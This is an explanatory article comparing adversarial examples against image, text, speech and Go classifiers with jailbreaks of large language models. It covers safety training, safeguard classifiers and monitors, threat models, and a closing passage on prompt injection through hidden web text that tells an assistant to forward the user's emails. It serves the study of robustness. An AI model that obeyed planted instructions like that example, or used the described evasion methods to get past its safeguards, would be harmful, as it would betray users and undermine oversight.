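# Jailbreaks and adversarial robustness: large language models compared with earlier classifiers

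## Classifiers, language models and their safeguards

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make a machine-learning system fail and how its builders can stop them. Most of the early work concerned classifiers, programs that sort images, emails or files into categories. In 2013 researchers showed that a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture can make an image classifier name the wrong object. Pictures altered in this way became known as adversarial examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a related weakness. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with such a request anyway.

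### Classifiers, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier's input is a long row of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel, and its labels might name a thousand kinds of object. A spam filter needs only two labels. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), developers usually build a classifier by collecting examples with known labels and adjusting the function to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the function does on those examples.

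As a toy example, suppose a classifier takes only two pixels as input, x₁ and x₂, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and labels the picture "cat" or "dog". It computes a score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and turns it into a probability of "cat", p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If p is above one half, the label is "cat". When the picture shows a cat, a common loss is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards 0.

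A cat picture with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4 has a score of 0.4, so p is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. The label is right, but only narrowly. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each pixel, that measure how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. Here the slopes are about −0.80 for the first pixel and +1.20 for the second, so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second raises the loss.

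| Picture | x₁, x₂ | Score | Probability of "cat" | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | cat |
| Both pixels brighter by 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 | cat |
| Each pixel moved 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss | 0.7, 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | dog |

Both altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount per pixel, but only the one that follows the gradient changes the label. Developers also use gradients, but they adjust the weights (the 2 and the −3) to lower the loss on fixed pictures. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. Real classifiers have far more pixels and weights, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an attacker can still follow the loss gradient back to the input.

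### Language models

A language model also produces probabilities, but over tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of models from the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Given the text so far, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the text the model starts from and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the tokens of its answer, the probability of the whole answer is

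P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Each step is therefore a classification with 201,088 labels. Chaining these steps changes the problem, because a 100-token answer, a short paragraph, could be any of roughly 10⁵³⁰ sequences. Nobody can list the right ones in advance.

The starting text x is the prompt. It includes what the user types and usually standing instructions from the developer, the earlier conversation, and any documents or web pages the system has fetched. These parts can conflict, so OpenAI trained gpt-oss to give system and developer instructions priority over the user's, and to give tool output the lowest priority.

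An attacker can change a pixel slightly, for example from 0.8 to 0.7, but can change a prompt only in whole tokens. The model still has gradients, but Rando and colleagues note that they are a much poorer guide for choosing tokens than for adjusting pixels.

### Pretraining, safety training and refusal

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, the same formula as in the cat example. To predict chemistry textbooks well, a model must learn a good deal of chemistry, including information its developers don't want it to share.

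Later stages, together called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant using far less data. Closed developers rarely give figures for this, but the Allen Institute for AI published all of the training data for its Olmo 3 model family. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for the version with 7 billion weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of that. Only a small part of post-training is about safety. When the 7-billion-weight model learned to reason from worked examples, 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts, or about 4%, came from safety datasets. In the next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the share was about 6%. These figures are for one open model, and a count of prompts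 does not measure how strongly each one shapes behaviour.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of doing it:

- Supervised fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) shows the model example requests together with the answers it should give, including refusals.
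- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds a written chain of reasoning that justifies each decision.
- Preference optimisation gives the model two answers to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

In tests on three models of 8 to 9 billion weights, the choice among the three methods changed how the model computes a refusal internally. No method met every goal: refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits.

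The classic refusal is just an apology. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the training behind it as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model should comply fully if the prompt is safe and decline if it is not. In effect, developers are training a two-label classifier into the language model. The paper considers this brittle because it depends so much on the intent suggested by a request's wording. It proposes training the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, which moves the judgement from the request to the output.

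Refusal training does not remove what a model already knows, and it may not teach the model much about harm. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that researchers can tell from a pretrained model's internal activity whether a request is harmful, before any safety training. Post-training mainly strengthened the link between this signal and refusal, and did not consistently sharpen the signal itself. If this holds generally, interrupting that link would be enough for a jailbreak to succeed, even if the model still detected the harm.

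Developers can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and cut several biology-related datasets by about half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). No prompt can extract what a model never learned, but the filter also removes some legitimate biology.

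### Safeguard classifiers

Deployed systems add monitors because refusal is unreliable, according to *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026). These monitors, also called safeguard classifiers, are separate models that check a language model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, but neither checked the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt, since a coded answer can look harmless on its own.

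Their final system works in two stages. The first is a linear probe. It takes numbers that the language model already computes while writing, multiplies them by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. This is the two-pixel cat classifier on a larger scale, and it adds almost no computation. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to the second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier.

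False alarms limit how strict such a system can be. When Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs silently alongside real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. Their system covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers also covered cybersecurity and most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic warned that they would sometimes flag harmless requests, and reported that they intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they intervened, the user got an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal.

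Developers can add or remove these layers without changing the language model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. A failed attack on a commercial chatbot may therefore reveal little about the language model, because a classifier may have blocked the attack. Like other classifiers, these safeguards can have adversarial examples.

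### What an attacker wants, knows and may change

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find failures that an attacker is searching for. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, but an attacker may find it quickly. They therefore ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an image classifier, one threat model is an attacker who wants any wrong label, knows all the weights and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. Without a threat model, nobody can refute the claim that a defence works, because its defenders can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope.

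White-box access means that the attacker can see a model's weights and compute its gradients, as a researcher can after downloading gpt-oss. Black-box access means that the attacker sees only what the model returns, as a chatbot user does. NIST calls anything in between grey-box access, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights. Usage varies somewhat. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, count an attacker who sees the raw scores behind the token probabilities as white-box. Carlini and colleagues treat access to predicted probabilities as a generous kind of black-box access. They advise defenders to assume white-box access, because a defence that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box one, but not necessarily the reverse.

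An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs against the particular defence in place. If a defence blurs every picture before classifying it, an adaptive attacker looks for a change that survives the blur. Adaptive attacks have broken many published defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defences' creators had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so withstanding a standard set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

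An attack transfers when it is built on one model and works on another. Someone without access to a commercial chatbot's weights might use gradients to develop a prompt on a downloaded model, then paste it into the chatbot. When attacks transfer, keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than it seems to.

Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the model's refusals away, and that after release the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. Rando and colleagues remark that this threat would be trivial for a classifier, since anyone who can retrain an image classifier can make it inaccurate but gains nothing by doing so. A language model without its refusals, however, keeps much of the knowledge the attacker wants.

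### How far the two failures can be compared

Both classifiers and language models fail on inputs chosen to make them fail. A classifier's errors are wrong labels, which anyone who has the right labels can count. A language model's failure is to give help it should have refused. Its answer may contain no mistakes, and if it gives instructions for a weapon, the failure is worse the more accurate they are. Someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and people disagree about that more than they do about what animal is in a picture.

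Attackers also have much more freedom against a language model than against an image classifier. An attack on an image has to be small, because a large change could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label. A jailbreak can use any prompt, because the model should never give the forbidden answer. Some researchers think the defender's task is nonetheless simpler for language models, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whereas a classifier has to be right about everything. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and measure than attacks on classifiers, a problem that remains largely unsolved.

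That argument is about how difficult the research is, and it leaves open whether the newer models are easier to break. Answering that question requires knowing how often each kind of model fails, against what sort of attacker, and whether a wrong label and a forbidden answer can be counted on the same scale.

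## How robust earlier models are to adversarial inputs

Researchers who attack image classifiers work with an exact definition of failure. Suppose f is a classifier, x is a picture and y is its correct label. An adversarial example is a second picture, x + δ, for which

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Here δ is a list of changes, one per pixel value, and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest change. The perturbation bound ε limits the change to each value separately. With ε = 8/255, an attacker may alter every value in the picture, but none by more than about 3% of the brightness range. Some researchers instead limit ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay nearly the same. Both limits are meant to ensure that y is still the right answer.

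Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted δ. Nobody can try every δ, even on the tiny colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class collection. Each photograph has 3,072 values, and at 8/255 each value can take up to 17 settings, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for a δ that makes the classifier mislabel the picture, and report the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right. A stronger attack can only lower that share, so most published figures are upper limits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this favours the attacker, who needs only one successful attack to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

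### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Two papers from 2013 usually get credit for discovering adversarial inputs. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues followed the gradient to find inputs that fooled classifiers, some trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and others to detect malicious PDF files. They let the attacker add material to the PDFs but not remove any, because removing parts could break the file. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a deep network give it a chosen wrong label. The altered photographs looked just like the originals to a person. Many also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, an early sign that attacks transfer between models.

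That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In the two-pixel example, this step changed the classification from cat to dog with ε = 0.1. In the paper's best-known example, a network classified an image as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change no larger than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

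A single step relies on the slopes staying the same all the way to the edge of the permitted range. In a deep network they change, so the repeated form of the attack takes smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ, y))).

α sets the step size. Proj clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this procedure, called projected gradient descent, the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Athalye and colleagues ran their own gradient attacks for between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the search took to settle.

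Madry and colleagues also built a defence from the same procedure. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training pictures themselves, adversarial training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the worst picture within reach of each one:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

For each batch of pictures, the developer first attacks the pictures using the current weights (the inner maximum), then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked pictures correctly (the outer minimum).

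Training a network against a weak attack gives a false impression of robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples made in one step. Madry and colleagues later found that such networks resisted the one-step attack on CIFAR-10 but had 0% accuracy against the multi-step version. Stronger attacks take more computation, because each extra step requires another pass through the network. According to *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), adversarial training can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

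### Defences that failed

Researchers proposed many other defences that were meant to involve smaller trade-offs. Some tried to detect adversarial images, some to clean them up, and some to thwart the attacker with randomness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this history as a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods.

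In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, which stopped an attacker from computing a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. The team broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

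Several of the seven defences put a processing step with no usable gradient, such as one that cleaned up the picture, in front of the classifier. Since the cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, the attackers ran the defence forwards as normal but computed the gradient as if the cleaning step left the picture unchanged. Against defences that altered the picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and the last to 55%. The two defences that did not hide their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of about 8/255, and the other kept 15% at half that bound.

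The paper also lists symptoms of hidden gradients, such as a one-step attack beating a repeated one, or an attacker who cannot see the weights doing better than one who can. Another symptom is accuracy that stays above 0% when δ has no limit, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defences they chose, most of which had been tested this way. They chose papers to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so their result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. However, they reported every defence they had picked, and all but one group of defenders accepted the result. The remaining group did not reply.

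One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. It deliberately ruins the gradient by making the network's output change abruptly when a picture changes slightly. An adaptive attack cut the robust accuracy of one such network to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for attacks like this. They thought the defenders had often reused attacks built to break other defences, without asking what would break their own. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

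### AutoAttack and the RobustBench figures

A careful adaptive attack takes expert time, and two defences tested with different attacks are hard to compare. Croce and Hein introduced a common test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with the same settings for every model, so a defender cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. Two are versions of the repeated gradient attack with different loss functions. Another searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches of the picture and uses no gradients, which makes it useful against defences that hide their gradients. A picture counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it, because two attacks with the same overall success rate often succeed on different pictures.

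AutoAttack is too strong for ranking ordinary classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it cut accuracy below 10% for nearly all models without special training, so the paper used a weaker test. The paper also notes a criticism that AutoAttack's changes to inputs are easy to detect, although a detector would also have to withstand adaptive attacks.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack. They generally admit only defences that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop on each input, because others often just make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. They also accept stronger attacks from outsiders and record the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each defence.

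Those outside attacks have changed the ranking. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already robust network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An attack that approximated the gradient of the added operation cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% that RobustBench gives for the original network. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attacks they had built on its base network. The survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, using the uncorrected score of 75.28%.

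A network that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024 leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first, and the leaderboard's newest CIFAR-10 entries also date from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher figure, 74.97%, which is not on the leaderboard.

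ImageNet is a harder test, with larger photographs in a thousand classes, and the usual perturbation bound is 4/255. *MIMIR*, which first trains a network to fill in hidden parts of attacked pictures, leads the RobustBench table. Wang and colleagues reached much higher robust accuracy with a billion-weight network and more than a billion images, but their result is not in that table.

| Test | Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
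|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | RobustBench leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | RobustBench leader | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

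The adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues has remained robust under later attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy under attack at 47%, and AutoAttack lowered that only to 44.04%, while the accuracy of most competing defenses from the same conference collapsed. Every strong result since then has also used adversarial training, with larger networks and far more images.

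A large part of the gain in robustness comes from extra training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the leading model's developers added 300 million synthetic ones. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller network on the real images alone, it classified 56.85% of images correctly under a repeated gradient attack. Accuracy rose to 73.77% when they used nine synthetic images for every real one.

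Small differences in accuracy on ImageNet deserve little weight, because researchers test on samples of the full set. The table from Croce and colleagues lists the robust network Swin-L at 59.56% accuracy under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists what appears to be the same network at 62.3% on a different sample of 1,000 images.

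Robust training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. When the two had exactly the same architecture, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points across four tests. The table above understates the loss on CIFAR-10 because its ordinary model is fairly old, and the best ordinary classifiers now reach 99.5% on that test.

### What a proof can guarantee

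Any of the figures in the table could fall if someone finds a better attack. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no attack within a stated bound can change the label of a particular image. The most widely used certification method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each one, and runs an ordinary classifier on all of them. The label with the most votes is the answer. Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least p₁ on a noisy copy, and every other label has a probability of at most p₂. Then no change can alter the outcome of the vote as long as

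‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the picture barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the old and new distributions overlap heavily and only a limited share of the votes can switch. More noise widens the distribution and can enlarge the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

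Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5, which is a small bound. A picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013. This is about a third of 1/255, whereas attackers on the leaderboard are allowed 4/255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* makes the more general criticism that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see and take a lot of computation to obtain. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, and the guarantee still had a small chance of error because they had to estimate the probabilities from a sample.

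Other methods prove robustness by tracking how far each layer's output can move when the input changes. RobustBench includes one such network for CIFAR-10, tested with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the images it classifies correctly under attack. However, it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

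### Text, speech and Go

A bound such as 8/255 makes no sense for text, because a word cannot change by 3%. Researchers who attacked text models had to decide what counted as a fair change, and their criteria differed.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph. They added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. It resembled the question but concerned a different person, place or number, so the right answer stayed the same. To write it, they changed key words in the question, invented a fake answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement, which crowd workers then corrected. The added sentence lowered the average score of sixteen published models from 75% to 36%, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. In another version, they searched for the string of words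 that lowered a model's score most, whether or not it was grammatical, and the average score of four models fell to 7%.

The researchers also gave the altered paragraphs to people, whose score fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. Part of that drop came from the scoring, which kept the worst result over several added sentences for each question, so an ordinary mistake on any one of them counted as a success for the attacker.

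*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. It first deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the classifier's output most. It then replaces those words until the label changes, using only substitutes that a separate model rates as close in meaning. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its weights. On film reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words.

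It is less clear whether the altered reviews kept their original meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked TextFooler and a similar attack with human readers and found that the substitutions often changed the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the similarity limits to match human judgement, the attack success rate on the same classifiers fell by more than 70 percentage points. Lowering ε in an image attack would also reduce the success rate, but researchers could see the new bound and compare results at the same ε.

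Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) dropped the requirement of preserving meaning. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, they searched for a short run of tokens that would cause the same error when added to any input. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would rise if one token replaced another:

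(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL,

where e and e′ are the number lists for the old and new tokens. The estimate is crude, because a token swap is a large jump. The attackers therefore used it only to make a shortlist and then ran the model on each candidate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a single added word cut accuracy on one class of examples from 89.94% to 0.55%. The same method found a trigger that made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text after harmless openings. The attackers found it on the smallest GPT-2 model, and it also worked on a larger one.

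Speech recognition is closer to the image case, because a recording is a row of continuous numbers. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open speech-to-text system, with full access to its weights. They chose ten wrong transcriptions for each of 100 recordings, and the attack made DeepSpeech output the chosen transcription every time. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak amplitude was about 3% of the recording's. The altered files worked when fed directly to the program but not when played through a loudspeaker.

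The Go results are the hardest to attribute to weak models. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a program that plays far above human level. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program could query KataGo's network but could not use its gradients. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacking program plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to defend until it is too late. Human experts learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

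In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of repairing this weakness. They trained KataGo on hand-made positions containing the trap, alternated for several rounds between training a new attacker and training KataGo against it, and built a Go program on a different kind of network. Some of the repaired programs beat the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, so the programs had learned to handle the examples they saw rather than the general tactic. The result is discouraging because Go should be an easy case. Its rules are fixed, the winner is always clear, and the defender can generate unlimited practice games.

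The closest forerunners of today's language models are reading-comprehension models, sentence classifiers and Go programs. All take discrete inputs, either words or moves, and their attackers never shared a bound like ε = 8/255. One group allowed an extra sentence, another synonyms and another a meaningless prefix, while in Go attackers could play any legal move. Speech recognition had no agreed bound either, but its attacks could at least be compared in decibels. Without a common bound, text and Go could have no equivalent of the RobustBench table, and it is hard to tell how much progress their defenders made.

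### Do small perturbations matter?

Even for images, some researchers doubted that the standard bound on the size of a change described a real danger. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for practical situations in which an attacker would have to keep a change too small to see, and found few convincing ones. A common example was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, but someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over or cover it. A spammer needs a message that sells something and gets past the filter, whether or not it resembles an earlier message.

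An attacker who can choose any input may not need adversarial examples at all. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such an attacker can beat any imperfect classifier by showing it an input it already gets wrong. The leading CIFAR-10 network mislabels 6.32% of unaltered pictures, so the attacker needs about sixteen tries on average. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to start from what a real attacker wants and can do, and to study larger changes to inputs when the attacker would use them.

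The usual defense of the small bound is that robustness to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who may change a picture in any way may also make a tiny change, so a classifier that fails within 8/255 will fail under any looser rule that still permits such changes. This argument is sound, but it applies only where attackers can make fine adjustments to the input, which someone holding a printed sign up to a camera may be unable to do. The small bound also gave researchers a problem precise enough to catch their own false claims, though doing so still took them years. It is now useful for language models too, since many accept pictures and an attacker can adjust the pixels of an uploaded file at will.

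Results from robust classifiers suggest that training against one kind of change to an image is not sufficient for robustness to others. Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network only against changes limited by ‖δ‖∞. Its accuracy was 70.4% when the limit applied to ‖δ‖₂ instead, but only 46.7% when it applied to the sum of the absolute changes, ‖δ‖₁. Croce and colleagues tested three robust CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy artificial fog. Their accuracies were between 22.0% and 38.8%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary model. Fog was a large exception, since adversarial training improved accuracy when averaged over many kinds of corruption.

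Reznik and colleagues tested classifiers further from the standard bound. They generated 1,008 new images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted better. A person's answer matched the majority view of the other participants about 86% of the time. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images meant to make it disagree with another model, which is about chance. The images targeted these models' weak points, so the results do not measure everyday performance. But 17 other robust models not used to make the images matched people's answers only 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

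## What counts as a jailbreak

Researchers who study jailbreaks cannot count wrong labels, so they need a different test of success.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, start with a harmful request P that a model M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T, which turns P into a new prompt, T(P). The jailbreak succeeds if

J(M(T(P)), P) = true.

M(T(P)) is the model's answer to the rewritten prompt, and J is the judge, which decides whether that answer fulfils the original request, P. T can be any rewriting, such as translating the request, surrounding it with other text or spreading it over several turns of conversation. The judge compares the answer with P and ignores T(P), because the rewritten prompt may look nothing like the original. If someone disguises a request for malware as a scene from a novel, the judge has to check whether the answer contains working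 malware and can ignore the plot.

For a commercial product, M must mean the whole system, including any safeguard classifiers, because an attacker has to get past all of it. "Refuse" must also be read loosely. Blocked requests to Claude Fable 5 go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a refusal by Fable means only that Fable itself does not answer.

### How the definition differs from that of an adversarial example

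An adversarial example satisfies f(x + δ) ≠ y with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The jailbreak formula has no counterpart to ε, since T(P) may be a thousand times as long as P and share no words with it. In practice, the attacker's limit is effort, measured in attempts, hours of skilled work and the cost of computation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the company's aim as making the broadest jailbreaks very expensive to produce. Effort is a much looser limit than ε, because the effort required varies with the attacker's skill and falls whenever someone publishes a better method.

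The formula also has no correct answer y for the judge to check a response against. Many different responses would fulfil a harmful request, and many would properly decline it, from a bare apology to a safe partial answer.

The defender's goal also differs. A classifier should satisfy f(x) = y(x) for every picture x, whereas a language model's answer M(x) should stay out of a set H of harmful answers, which is supposed to be the same for every prompt x. For example, working instructions for making a nerve agent are unacceptable in reply to any prompt from the public. In principle, a monitor could therefore judge an answer without knowing how the attacker obtained it.

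This works less well for cybersecurity. A company may hire someone to break into its own network, who needs much the same help as a criminal. In a later account of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic accepts that for many such tasks the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. For these tasks, H depends on the input and also on facts about the user that the input may not reveal.

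### Prompt injection, fine-tuning and models that never refused

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas a prompt injection usually targets the user through instructions that a third party has planted in something the model reads. For example, hidden text on a web page might tell an assistant that is summarising the page to forward the user's emails to a stranger. Forwarding an email is an ordinary task that no developer trains a model to refuse, so J is the wrong test, and a judge would need to know what the user wanted. Training a model to rank fetched documents below the user's instructions, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, helps against injections but does nothing about harmful requests that the user types. Attackers can also combine the two attacks by planting text that uses a jailbreak to get past the model's refusals.

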